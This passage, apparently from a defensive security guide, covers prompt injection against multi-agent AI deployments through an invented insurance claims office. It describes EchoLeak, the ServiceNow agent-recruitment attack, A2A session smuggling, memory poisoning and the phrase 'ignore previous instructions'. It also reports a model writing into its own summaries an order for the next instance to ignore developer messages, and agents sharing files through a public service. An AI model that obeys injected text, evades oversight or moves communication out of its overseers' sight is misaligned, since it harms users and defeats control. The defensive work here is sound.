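In April 2026 Google reported on a search for indirect prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. Software first picked out pages containing common injection phrases, such as variants of "ignore previous instructions". Google then used its Gemini model to assess the purpose of the suspicious text and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results. The later steps were needed because most of the phrase matches were harmless,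 and many came from research papers and security articles about prompt injection.

Much of what remained was hardly an attack. Some site owners hid jokes that changed an assistant's tone, others told assistants to recommend their business, and one tried to send AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. A few pages tried to steal data, and some tried to make an agent delete the user's files. Google thought most of these were individuals' experiments or pranks, far less sophisticated than the attacks in published research.

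Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. One three-month change is too little to project from, and Google doesn't give the number of pages behind the percentage. The study counts attempts and doesn't measure whether any agent obeyed them. The archive leaves out most social media, and the scan may miss unusual wording. A larger gap for the invented claims office is that strangers' text reaches it in private emails and attachments, which a crawl of public pages doesn't contain.

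*Fooling AI Agents*, published a month earlier by Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, is more alarming. It concludes from the company's own monitoring data that adversaries are already using web injections in attacks. Its main example is a scam ad for "military glasses" whose page contained 24 separate attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the ad. But Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack getting past a deployed ad checker.

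The two reports differ more in how they grade severity than in what they found. Unit 42 bases severity on what the injected text is meant to make an agent do, partly because defenders can rarely see which injections succeed. A hidden comment telling an agent to delete its database therefore counts as critical, even if no agent that reads it has access to a database. Data destruction made up 14.2% of the intents in Unit 42's data, so a SOC that ranked attacks on this scale alone might begin by preparing for pranks.

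### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is stronger evidence because it worked in a widely used product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the research group Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished the patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings in June.

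*EchoLeak*, a case study by Reddy and Gujral, describes an attack that required only one crafted email. The attack combined ways around several defenses, including Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions and its removal of links. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, called it an extended version of a known pattern, in which hostile text makes the assistant look up private data and put it into the address of a link. Opening that address sends the data to the attacker's server. The EchoLeak attack was worse than most earlier variants because it required no action by the employee.

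Microsoft said no attacker had reached customers' data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. EchoLeak is therefore a demonstrated vulnerability in a deployed product, with no known victims. Reddy and Gujral call it a "real-world" exploit in their subtitle, which is accurate if "real-world" means that the vulnerable product was in actual use.

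Willison calls the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Copilot combined all three in one assistant. In the claims office, they are spread across three agents: the mail reader sees the hostile text, the document retriever has the private data and the correspondence agent can send it out. A team that checked each agent separately would miss the trifecta in the office as a whole.

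### Attacks between agents in real products

The clearest multi-agent case comes from ServiceNow, which makes software that companies use to manage support tickets. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that the security firm AppOmni had turned agents in ServiceNow's Now Assist against their own users. An agent that can't finish a task alone can find and recruit others. The default settings allow this and group agents deployed to the same channel into one team, often without the customer realising it.

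Aaron Costello, a researcher at AppOmni, created a ServiceNow user who could open tickets but not read anyone else's. In one ticket's description, he told any agent that read it to copy the contents of a second, confidential ticket into the first, and said it could ask other agents for help. An administrator then asked an agent whose only job was to read and summarise tickets to categorise the first ticket. The agent recruited another that could change records, and the confidential text appeared in the attacker's ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout.

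The attack worked because the agents ran with the administrator's permissions, not those of the person who wrote the ticket. In other tests, Costello gave a malicious user the administrator role and sent records out by email. ServiceNow confirmed that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. AppOmni sells a product that detects such attacks, so it has an interest in the problem, but its description is specific enough for a customer to check. The attack was a demonstration, and the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of deployed agents hosted at MIT, lists it as risk research, not an incident.

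The evidence on A2A also consists of demonstrations. In October 2025 Unit 42 built a financial assistant that consulted a malicious research assistant. The research assistant slipped extra messages into the open session before returning the news summary it had been asked for. In one test, apparently innocent questions led the financial assistant to reveal its instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. In another, the financial assistant bought ten shares the user hadn't ordered. An ordinary chat window would probably have shown only the final summary. Unit 42 hadn't seen a real adversary use this attack, and considered the risk lower where one administrator controls every agent. LevelBlue, another security firm, proposed that a malicious agent could attract work by exaggerating its skills on its agent card so that the host picks it for every task.

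The evidence on poisoned add-ons and MCP servers is less clear. The OpenClaw trials described earlier took place in an isolated network. MITRE (2026) has since examined attacks on OpenClaw and looked for techniques that adversaries rely on repeatedly. Blocking one of these may break several attacks. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, cite an exploit of GitHub's MCP server as an example of a supply-chain risk, but they don't say whether anyone lost data. These sources don't establish how often poisoned components have harmed users, but it would be a mistake to assume that they haven't, because ordinary software has had trouble with malicious packages for years and agents' add-ons spread through similar marketplaces.

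### What the lack of known victims means

On one reading of this evidence, attacks on groups of agents are still mostly demonstrations. Google found little sign that adversaries had used the published research at scale, and the ServiceNow and A2A cases came from researchers. A SOC with a limited budget could reasonably prioritize phishing and ransomware, which have victims every day, over these attacks.

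Sotiropoulos and colleagues disagree, saying these "are not theoretical risks" but the experience of early adopters. The lack of reports may well be partly due to attacks going undetected. If the claims office had a one-in-ten chance of noticing each successful manipulation, there would be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that it noticed none of the first five. An organisation that doesn't record what its agents read can therefore learn very little from a year in which it detects no attacks.

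Undetected attacks are a more plausible explanation for the lack of data-theft reports than for the lack of reports about stolen payments. If a thief diverts a payment, the repair shop eventually asks for its money, so somebody learns that something went wrong, even if the insurer records it as ordinary invoice fraud. When a thief copies a customer file unnoticed, there is no similar complaint to reveal the theft.

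Google expects attempted attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated, because more capable agents are more valuable targets and automation makes attacks cheaper. Preparation takes months, but a SOC can act on this forecast without knowing the current rate of attack, because it can already examine the paths an adversary would use.

### What the shared catalogues provide

A SOC can take its names for attacks from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that adversaries use against AI systems, with countermeasures and case studies. ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional attacks, which many SOCs already use to label their alerts. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that one project helped to develop more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and 20 case studies. Users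 can now filter techniques by whether they are feasible, demonstrated or realized. Realized techniques are those that adversaries have used in real incidents, so the filter makes it easier to separate them from laboratory results.

ATLAS covered interactions between agents less well, at least in late 2025. The agent techniques listed in MITRE's *Updates* (2025) concern one agent's context, configuration and tools, for example discovering which tools an agent has or using one to send data out. They describe individual steps in the claims office well, but not how a claimant's text became a payment rule after passing through two agents and a memory store. MITRE now publishes monthly releases, so a team should check whether the current version covers this.

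The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, covers this problem in its seventh entry, insecure communication between agents, and its eighth, cascading failures. But the launch post by Sotiropoulos and colleagues gives an example for six of the ten entries, and not for these two. The seventh entry also fits only some attacks. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises it as unauthenticated or unprotected messages that allow spoofing or injection, but in the claims office attack, every message came from the agent that appeared to send it. An analyst would probably label that attack as memory poisoning (the sixth entry) followed by a cascading failure, and would still have to record which agent passed what to which.

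*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) tried to measure gaps in threat coverage by scoring 16 frameworks against 193 threats. OWASP's agentic work ranked first, with 65.3% coverage. The ranking deserves little weight because a generative model drafted the threats and one certified professional did the initial review. According to the abstract, no framework covers a majority of the threats in any category. That is impossible if 65.3% is the share of threats covered, so the figure may be an average score.

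### Ranking the scenarios

A SOC can't learn from the catalogues which attacks matter most in its own system. For that, it needs a map of its agents that shows what content each one reads, which agents and memory it can influence, and which tools it can use. The team then looks for paths from text an adversary could write to a harmful action. Some entry points are easy to miss. The claims office's document retriever never opens incoming mail, but it fetches earlier correspondence, much of it from strangers, so it is exposed in the same way as the ServiceNow agent that read a hostile ticket.

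Each complete path becomes a scenario, and the team scores it from 1 to 3 on four questions:

- Who can place content before which agent? A path open only to vetted partners scores 1, and one open to anybody with an email address scores 3.
- What authority is reachable from there? Reading harmless internal data scores 1, disclosing private data or stopping the service scores 2, and moving money or changing permissions scores 3. The team should check whose permissions apply, because in ServiceNow they belonged to the person who started the task.
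- How reversible is the harm? Harm that staff can undo within a day scores 1, and permanent harm scores 3.
- How visible is the path? If staff would notice within an hour the score is 1, and if no current alert or complaint would reveal the attack it is 3.

The method leaves out how often each attack happens, because nobody has a usable number. It uses the evidence instead to check that each step has worked somewhere. The invented office might score three scenarios as follows.

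| Scenario | Who can place content | Authority | Reversibility | Visibility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A claimant's email gets another customer's file sent out | Anyone: 3 | Customer files and outgoing mail: 2 | Nobody can take back a disclosure: 3 | It looks like a normal letter: 3 | 11 |
| A claimant's PDF changes a repair shop's bank details | Anyone: 3 | Payments: 3 | The shop can be paid again, but the stolen money may be gone: 2 | The shop eventually complains: 2 | 10 |
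| An email makes the agents repeat useless messages | Anyone: 3 | The whole office's work: 2 | Staff restart the agents and clear the backlog: 1 | Work stops at once: 1 | 7 |

The file leak comes first even though no money moves. It also has the strongest evidence of the three, since EchoLeak and the ServiceNow demonstration both extracted private data from real products. The evidence for the bank details attack includes the laboratory work on memory poisoning and Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much*, which showed that indirect injection could plant lasting instructions in the memory of an Amazon Bedrock agent.

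The office should prepare for both scenarios, because a one-point difference is too small to choose between them. If repair shops usually wait two months before chasing a payment, the second scenario's visibility score rises to 3 and the two scenarios tie. Preparing for the blocking attack can wait, because the existing system outage plan covers most of what staff would do.

### Keeping the list current

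Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, argues that indirect injection needs continuing work rather than a single fix. The list of attacks to prepare for also needs regular updates. A short review after each monthly ATLAS release is probably enough to catch new techniques and changes in maturity. A patch is not a good reason to delete a scenario. Microsoft patched EchoLeak, but any system that combines private data, hostile text and a way to send data out still needs a plan for that kind of theft.

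Changes to the organisation's own system are more urgent, so the team should rescore the list before those changes go live. A new tool can immediately raise the authority score, and a new model may be easier to manipulate than the old one. The team should also rescore after a near miss. If staff find hidden instructions in a claimant's attachment, somebody is attempting the attack, even if public reports don't mention it.

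A2A session smuggling isn't on the claims office's list because all five agents belong to the insurer. Suppose the office later connects a repair chain's agent so that it can agree on estimates directly with the planner. Only that partner can place content in the connection, but its agent reads messages from its own customers, so the team scores entry at 2. The path leads to payments (3), some of the money may be unrecoverable (2), and staff who see only the final estimate would miss the extra messages (3). The total is 10, so the team needs a playbook for this scenario before the connection opens.

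## Preparing the deployment: inventory, identities, permissions and stop controls

The playbooks for these scenarios will assume that the team has already prepared an inventory of the agents, an identity for each one, rules on what each may do, and controls that stop part or all of the system. An analyst can't pause the payments agent unless somebody has built a way to do so, and can't work out which agents a false note may have reached without a list of what each agent reads. The order of preparation matters because a rule has to name an agent, and a stop control has to cut off a known credential or connection.

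The most detailed official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from five countries published in May. It recommends dozens of practices but doesn't rank them or give evidence of how well each one works. It generally advises using agents only for low-risk tasks without sensitive data, and putting resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. The invented claims office falls outside that advice because its agents read private files and pay out money.

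### The agent inventory

An inventory has one entry per agent. The claims office's entry for its mail reader might look like this.

| Item | Mail reader |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of claims intake |
| Model | Exact version, and the date it last changed |
| Standing instructions | Version 14, with a stored copy |
| Tools | Mailbox (read only), PDF converter |
| Memory stores | Shared notes (read and write) |
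| Can message | Planner |
| Can delegate to | Nobody |
| Credentials | Mailbox key, memory key |
| Work that stops without it | All new claims by email |

Saul, of Amazon Web Services (AWS), lists six kinds of credentials that AI systems create: service accounts, API keys, OAuth tokens, trust between agents, pipeline credentials and orchestration secrets. In his experience, they never appear in the inventories that responders use. He recommends giving each credential a human owner who understands the technology and the business, and a tested procedure for revoking it. Otherwise, a team may discover which part of the business relied on a key only after revoking it.

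An inventory also goes out of date, partly because some agents can create sub-agents while they work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regularly comparing the list with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't on it. Refusing access is probably the more useful measure, because someone will soon report that an unlisted agent doesn't work, and the team will then learn that it exists.

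### A separate identity for each agent

If all five agents in the claims office shared one account, the bank would see the same name on every request, and the team couldn't revoke one agent's access without stopping the others. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys and replacing permanent credentials with short-lived ones that expire when the job ends.

On AWS, an agent's basic role applies to everything it does, but the agent can request temporary credentials with narrower permissions and use different ones for each MCP connection. If each credential permits only what its connection needs, an attacker who steals the one for a document archive can't use it to access a bank account.

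An identity only proves which program is acting. The agencies also suggest requiring agents to prove cryptographically that they are running the expected, unmodified code. That would catch code tampering, but a manipulated agent would still pass because its code is unchanged.

### How a handoff loses the user and the purpose

Suppose a claims handler, Priya Shah, is responsible for claim 4471, a windscreen repair with a £600 limit.

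1. The claims system starts a run and gives the planner the claim number, Shah's name, the purpose and the limit.
2. The planner approves a bill for £480 and tells the payments agent to pay Northside Glass £480. It leaves out the claim number, Shah's name and the limit.
3. The payments agent calls the bank tool with its own key.
4. The bank tool finds that the key is valid and sends the money.

The bank tool can verify that the payments agent made the request, but not that anyone authorised this payment. It would also have paid £4,800, or paid the same bill twice. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the transitive delegation problem. Each handoff may shorten, change or drop the context, so a properly authenticated action can end up with no connection to the original authorisation.

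OAuth, a common standard for granting one program access to another, is a partial remedy. An agent can exchange its own credential and the user's token for a new "on-behalf-of" token that names both separately (*AI Identity*, 2026). The bank tool would then receive a token showing that the payments agent was acting for Shah. Further handoffs can add more names, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording a chain of delegation doesn't narrow the authority passed along it. If Shah may pay any claim up to £10,000, the payments agent might be able to as well.

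### Signed delegation tokens

A signed delegation token records the purpose and limits of the delegation as well as the names of the sender and recipient. *SentinelAgent* (2026) defines a token with fields for the sender, the recipient, the permitted actions, the intent, the policy rules, the expiry time, a signature and a hash of the previous token. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the token changes. For claim 4471, the main fields might read as follows.

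| Field | Token for the run | Token for the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| From | Claims system, for Priya Shah | Planner |
| To | Planner | Payments agent |
| Purpose | Settle claim 4471 | Pay the repair bill on claim 4471 |
| Permitted actions | Read the file, pay up to £600, write to the customer | Pay up to £480 to Northside Glass's registered account |
| Expires after | 30 minutes | 5 minutes |
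| Previous token | None | Hash of the run's token |

*AgentCap* (2026) describes how a tool could check such a chain. The payments agent presents both tokens, and the checking software works back from the newer one to the original. At each step it verifies the signature, confirms that the new token grants no more than its parent, and checks that nobody has revoked either token. Finally, it checks the original token's signature against the key of the central policy engine. If the planner tries to issue a £4,800 token from one limited to £600, the software rejects it as malformed. Separate rules determine which types of agent may delegate to which others, and how long a chain may be.

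*SentinelAgent* requires every chain to start with a human user, but most of the claims office's runs start with an email from a stranger. Putting Shah's name on the first token doesn't mean she has read the email. The token's limits should therefore come from the claim record, never from the email or the planner's interpretation of it, because an adversary who wrote the email could otherwise influence what the token allows.

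Speed doesn't appear to be a serious obstacle. *AIP* (2026), which proposes an Agent Identity Protocol for MCP and A2A, reports that the protocol accounted for 0.086% of the total delay in one multi-agent deployment and that each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes. The protocol rejected all 600 attacks in the developers' own tests, but this protection doesn't extend to a manipulated agent that misuses a valid token.

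Deciding what counts as "narrower" is harder. Access to one customer's file is narrower than access to the whole archive, but it isn't obvious whether "resolve a complaint" is narrower than "write to a customer". *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that narrowing a permission requires an ordering of permissions, and that limiting which resources an agent can reach is easier than limiting everything it might do. An insurer that owns all five agents can define its own ordering, but a partner's agent may use different terms. *AI Identity* finds no shared vocabulary for comparing them and no widely deployed token format with a verifiable chain. The agent identity project at NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, is still collecting comments. For now, a team would have to build much of this itself or settle for on-behalf-of tokens with strict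 checks at each tool.

### Revoking authority already passed on

Suppose the team revokes the planner's token after learning that an adversary has manipulated the planner. The payments agent still holds the token it received a minute earlier. If the bank tool checks only that token's signature and expiry time, it will accept the payment, because nothing in the token has changed.

Reusing saved decisions causes a similar problem. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a support system approves a scheduling component once, at start-up, and keeps relying on that approval after an attacker has taken the component over. The agencies recommend checking authority at every request instead. *AgentCap* checks for revocation at every step of the chain and never reuses an earlier result. This means the tool must be able to reach an up-to-date list of revoked tokens, and should refuse the call if it can't.

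Short expiry times limit the damage if that check fails. If a tenth of the claims office's 20,000 daily runs end in a payment, the planner issues about 14 payment tokens every ten minutes. With a ten-minute expiry and no revocation check, up to 14 unused tokens could still work after the planner loses its access. A one-minute expiry would reduce that to one or two.

An agent may also hold the same authority from two sources. A November 2026 survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describes a system called VERA in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent chain of authorisation remains valid. That makes sense if the document retriever also works for the audit department, because revoking the planner's grant shouldn't interrupt the auditors' work. But if the retriever is the manipulated agent, the team must revoke the retriever's identity, or it will keep reading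 files through the audit department's grant.

Revocation also does nothing about completed actions. The money has gone, and a false note written with a valid token stays in memory.

### Checking every tool call

The limits a token carries must be enforced outside the agent's standing instructions, because an injected instruction can override those. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* summarises guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute and three AWS specialists, who insist that "The model is never the control." They regard default-deny at the tool call as the most critical pattern in agent security. In this pattern, ordinary software examines each call before the tool runs and refuses anything that no rule expressly allows.

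The claims office might have these rules:

- The payments agent may pay a claim once, up to the approved amount, to the account in the supplier register.
- Only staff may change the register, after phoning the shop on a number already on file.
- The document retriever may open only the file for the claim in its token.
- The correspondence agent may write only to the customer on that claim.

The first rule stops the repair-shop theft described earlier even if the planner and the payments agent both act on the false note, because the account in the note doesn't match the one in the register. A valid delegation token that named only the amount and the shop would not stop the theft.

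Checks have to cover the details of a call as well as the name of the tool. The agencies describe an update agent with broad write access to the file system that is asked to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and does both. Both tasks involve writing to files, so a rule that allowed all file writes would let the agent destroy evidence.

Some rules also depend on earlier actions. Enforcing "Pay a claim once" requires a record of previous payments. Sixteen permitted payments of £30 would add up to the £480 approved for the windscreen, though none would look large on its own. *Bounded Agents* observes that standard delegation tokens don't limit combinations of permitted actions or account for earlier ones. Its proposed system keeps a history and a budget for each session so that it can reject prohibited combinations.

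### The three-property rule over a whole path

Rittenhouse and Johnson also recommend that no single agent combine untrusted content, sensitive data and outward communication, the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. According to Help Net Security, following this rule removes most of the risk. That is too optimistic for a group like the claims office, where the table of each agent's direct access shows that every agent follows the rule individually.

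| Agent | Untrusted content | Sensitive data | Outward action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail reader | Incoming email | No | No |
| Document retriever | Old letters | Customer files | No |
| Planner | No | No | No |
| Payments agent | No | Bank details | Payments |
| Correspondence agent | No | No | Letters and email |

The team can use the inventory to test the whole office. They draw an arrow wherever one agent can send another a message, delegate a task to it or write a note that it reads. They then follow the arrows to mark every agent that hostile text could reach, and do the same for sensitive data. An agent fails the test if it has both marks and can take outward actions. The mail reader and the document retriever can both write to the shared memory, which every agent reads, so all five agents get both marks. The payments agent and the correspondence agent fail because they can also take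 outward actions.

The office can't remove any of the three properties, because its job is to read strangers' letters, consult private files and reply, but it can limit what each agent can pass on. The mail reader could lose its permission to write shared notes and instead fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the claim number, date and amount. The original letter would stay in the claim file. The rules for the retriever and the correspondence agent already confine each run to one claim and one recipient, so a hostile email could at worst get the claimant's own file sent to the claimant.

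Some risk remains. A claim file may contain another driver's address, which the team would need to remove before a letter goes out. The retriever also reads old letters, so hostile instructions to approve a false claim in full can still reach the planner. The money would go to the claimant or a registered shop, so this looks more like ordinary insurance fraud, but the office still needs to set a payment limit above which a person decides the claim.

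### What AgenticCyOps measured

*AgenticCyOps* (Mitra, Patel and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many trust boundaries a design of this kind could remove. It defines a trust boundary as any point where one component accepts input from another without independently checking it. Its example is a SOC that runs on agents, with four agents, 16 tools, 12 memory stores and 12 outside feeds. If every agent can use everything, there are 200 boundaries. Giving each agent only its own tools and stores, and sending messages through a central host, leaves 56, a reduction of 72%. The paper calls this reduction a minimum because each remaining boundary also has at least one check.

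The size of the reduction depends heavily on the starting point. Dividing 16 tools among four agents is enough to cut the agent-to-tool connections from 64 to 16, and counting the tools' responses separately doubles the number removed. These connections and responses account for two-thirds of the boundaries removed. Seven of the eight "eliminated" boundaries for outside feeds were merged into another feed's path, so hostile text from those feeds could presumably still get in, although a filter now checks it.

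In the claims office, five agents that can all message each other have 20 one-way links. Routing every message through the planner leaves eight, a 60% reduction. That number can mislead, because the false payment rule would still spread through the shared memory.

Mitra and colleagues also traced four attack chains through their design. It blocks three of them within two steps each: a hostile alert that makes the monitoring agent call an administrator's tool, a false finding that one agent writes to memory for another, and a forged tool response that orders the deletion of a firewall rule. It only partly blocks the fourth, in which an agent leaks incident data and sends false threat reports to partner organisations. These results come from analysing the design, not from attacks on a live system. The memory result is the least certain because it depends on a filter recognising a false finding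 by comparing it with the evidence. The researchers acknowledge that the central host is a single point of failure, that an adversary could target the validators, and that they didn't measure the added delay.

### Designing the stop controls

Saul warns that killing a manipulated agent can corrupt the work of systems that depend on it, and that isolating a memory store can take down production. In some incidents he has seen, containment did more damage than the attacker. If a team's only stop control shuts down the whole system, the team may hesitate to use it, so narrower controls are worth building too.

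| Control | What it does in the claims office | What can still run | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one agent | Stops new work for the payments agent, suspends its credentials and holds its queue | Claims up to approval | Whether a half-finished payment goes out twice on restart |
| Cut one link | Blocks messages from the mail reader to the planner | Claims already in progress | Whether text still gets through by way of memory |
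| Freeze memory | Refuses new notes, with a second setting that also refuses reads | Runs that don't need notes | Whether agents guess when a note is missing |
| Disable one tool | Refuses every call to the bank | Reading, approval and letters | Whether letters promise payments that never leave |
| Stop everything | Halts all agents and revokes their credentials | Urgent claims, by hand | Whether staff get a list of unfinished runs |

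The memory control has a second setting, which blocks reads, because blocking new notes doesn't stop agents from reading a false one already stored. The team might block writes first and block reads only if it suspects that existing notes are false, since blocking reads interrupts more work.

All five controls have to work without the agents' cooperation. The software that schedules work, carries messages and checks tool calls should enforce them, because a manipulated agent may not obey a message asking it to stop. The controls shouldn't go through the planner either, since it may be the agent that was manipulated.

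Rittenhouse and Johnson also recommend circuit breakers, which suspend an agent automatically when it crosses a threshold. Choosing the threshold takes care. In the earlier example, a false note diverted about 12 payments a day. A breaker set to trip at five payments to a new account within an hour would never trip, while one set at three within a day would trip after about six hours. The second would also trip on payments to some honest shops that had just changed banks, but a phone call could resolve those cases.

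Before launch, the team should trigger each stop control mid-run on a test copy and time how long the last action takes to stop. At 14 runs a minute, a control that takes five minutes to work allows about 70 more runs to start. The agencies also recommend keeping earlier versions to return to, and making agents stop and ask a person when they are uncertain. Asking when uncertain is less useful against manipulation, however, because a successfully misled agent may be confident.

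### The cost in usefulness

These preparations make the office less useful. A form with fixed fields leaves out a claimant's explanation that she is in hospital and needs a quick answer. Agents without shared notes repeat work. Each check adds delay, and somebody has to update the rules whenever the business changes. Human approval is especially time-consuming. If staff spend two minutes on each of 2,000 daily payments, they need about 67 hours a day, which leaves little reason to have a payments agent.

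The usual reply is to match the checks to the harm an action could do. Mitra and colleagues suggest stricter validation for actions that are harder to reverse. Rittenhouse and Johnson would let low-impact actions run unattended when confidence is high, but send every high-impact action to a person regardless of confidence. If staff in the claims office reviewed only the largest payments and those to recently changed accounts, perhaps 5% of the total, they would need just over three hours a day. The mail reader could also pass unusual letters to a person instead of forcing them into the form.

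This reply is persuasive for payments, because the register and the approved amount limit what the unattended 95% can do. It is less persuasive for private data, because a single wrong letter can permanently disclose it and staff can't read every letter. The agents also must not control the classification, because a manipulated planner might label its own request low-risk. The agencies say that designers or operators should decide which actions need approval.

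The agencies' middle level of control requires several agents to approve moderate-stakes actions. This costs less than human review, but as with a vote, one false note can mislead every approver. At least one approver should check an independent source, such as the supplier register.

An office that wants to stay closer to the guidance can deploy in phases, as the agencies recommend, increasing access and autonomy as experience grows. The payments agent could start by preparing payments for staff to release, and later release small ones itself.

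## Recording what agents do

Some manipulation will get past the permissions and checks, and the team can investigate it only if software recorded what the agents read and did at the time. Most organisations already log their applications, but mainly to help engineers find failures, and an attacker can manipulate an agent without causing one.

### Why ordinary logs miss manipulation

In the invented claims office, before the team restricted its agents, the mail reader saved the thief's false payment rule in shared memory. The application log recorded the time, the mail reader's account, a success code and a response time of 41 milliseconds, much as it would have for a legitimate note. Four days later, the payments agent's call to the bank also succeeded, under an authorised account and at normal speed.

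The system log looks the same whether an agent deletes a file because its user asked it to or because it retrieved a poisoned document. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem a semantic gap. SC Media points out that standard SIEM rules react to volume, speed or known attack patterns. They don't close the gap, because one false note among thousands of true ones wouldn't trigger them.

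### What to record

Each record in this table answers a question that somebody will ask after an attack.

| Record | What to keep | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The text or file, its sender and how it arrived | Where did the hostile text enter? |
| Model calls | The full prompt, including retrieved documents and notes, and the output | What was in front of the agent when it chose? |
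| Messages | Sender, recipient and full text | Which other agents did the text reach? |
| Memory reads and writes | The text, the note's ID and the run involved | Did the text outlast the run, and who read it later? |
| Delegation | The token, its purpose, limits and expiry time | Had anyone authorised this action? |
| Tool calls | The tool, its arguments and its result | What happened outside the system? |
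| Versions | The model, standing instructions, tool descriptions and configuration | What would an investigator need to recreate the conditions? |

Memory reads are easy to leave out of the record because they change nothing. Without a record of them, the office could identify a false note but not the runs that used it. The record should contain both the query and the notes it returned, since the same query may return different notes later.

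Long-running agents also summarise their own work and continue from the summaries, which the team should log as memory writes. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, OpenAI found 27 working summaries in which an unreleased model had inserted instructions unrelated to its task. In one, the model told the next instance to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI described this as the model's own behaviour, but an adversary's text could also persist through such summaries.

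Version records have to cover components that other organisations control. An MCP server's owner can change a tool's description, and thereby change an agent's behaviour, without the claims office changing anything. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an inventory that would list each server's version, file hash, permissions and last audit date. The inventory is only a concept so far, with no software to produce it.

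SC Media suggests testing delegation records by picking any agent credential in use and checking whether the system can produce the whole chain back to a human within two minutes. If the chain ends at a stranger's email, the record should show that instead of naming the employee responsible for the claim.

### One event, field by field

This is the record the invented office would want of the mail reader saving the false rule.

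| Field | Value | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Event | E-88213, memory write, succeeded | Identifies the action and its outcome |
| Time | Monday, 10:42:07.318 | Puts events in order |
| Trace ID | 7c1e… | Connects the event to the rest of its run |
| Parent | Model call E-88209 | Leads to the full prompt |
| Agent | Mail reader, with its own key | Identifies the program that acted |
| Delegation | Token D-551: summarise the new claim | Shows that nobody asked for a payment rule |
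| Target | Shared notes, new note N-2093 | Lets the team find later reads of the note |
| Content | A hash, and a link to the encrypted text | Preserves the wording without copying it everywhere |
| Sources | PDF A-3307, attached to a claimant's email | Shows that an outsider wrote the material |
| Versions | Exact model, instructions 14, configuration 31 | Records the conditions |

The most obvious omission from an ordinary log is the sources field. The software around the agent has to fill it in by listing every item that software put into the prompt. If the model filled it in, the hidden text in the PDF could cause the model to falsely record "head office" as the source.

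### Following one run across agents and organisations

A trace is the linked record of all the model calls, messages, memory operations and tool calls in one run. When a claim arrives, the claims system generates a random trace ID. Each operation, called a span, gets its own ID and records the ID of the operation that led to it. When the mail reader sends the planner a summary, the mail reader's software puts the trace ID and the current span ID in the message's header. The planner's software then adds the trace ID to every operation the planner performs and records the mail reader's span as the parent. Calls to tools over the web can carry the same two IDs in a standard header called "traceparent". The models don't need to see the IDs, and relying on them to copy the IDs would give an adversary something else to manipulate.

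Trace IDs alone don't connect a run that writes to shared memory with a later run that reads from it. For example, an agent that reads mail might save a note on Monday under one trace ID, and a payments agent might read it on Friday under another. The memory software should store the writing run's trace ID with the note and record a link to that ID whenever another run reads the note. Each reading run should keep its own trace ID, because hundreds of unrelated runs might read the same note, and reusing the writer's ID would merge them all into one trace.

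The trace also breaks at any tool that drops the header. The bank probably won't keep the office's trace ID, but it will keep a payment reference, so the office can use a unique code as the reference and record it in its own trace. If a repair chain's agent later joins over A2A, that company will hold its own logs and may delete them sooner, so the contract should specify what it records and how long it keeps those records. A manipulated partner could also send a false or reused trace ID, so the office should generate its own ID at the boundary and store the partner's ID alongside it, marked as unverified.

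Agents may also communicate through channels that nobody designed for messages. Mediafax reports that OpenAI agents working together on a spreadsheet couldn't open each other's files, so they uploaded the workbook to a public service for the others to download. A message log would not have shown that exchange, but records of tool calls and network connections might have.

An unbroken trace can show that the planner received a summary from the mail reader, but it still cannot show which sentence of the summary came from the claimant. Agents preserve that information better when they pass structured fields, each labeled with its source, instead of free text.

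### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how software records traces and other operating data. Its semantic conventions are shared names for operations and fields, so that records from different products can be combined. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, recent releases added AI conventions for details of tool definitions and calls (version 1.38), MCP (1.39), document retrieval (1.40), and workflows (1.41).

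OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* still has the status "Development". Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June, and that the repository had no official release as of 21 August. Names can still change, as they did in version 1.37, when "gen_ai.provider.name" replaced "gen_ai.system". A saved search for the old name would find nothing in newer records, and an analyst could take the empty result to mean that nothing suspicious had happened. Each event should therefore include the version of the conventions it follows.

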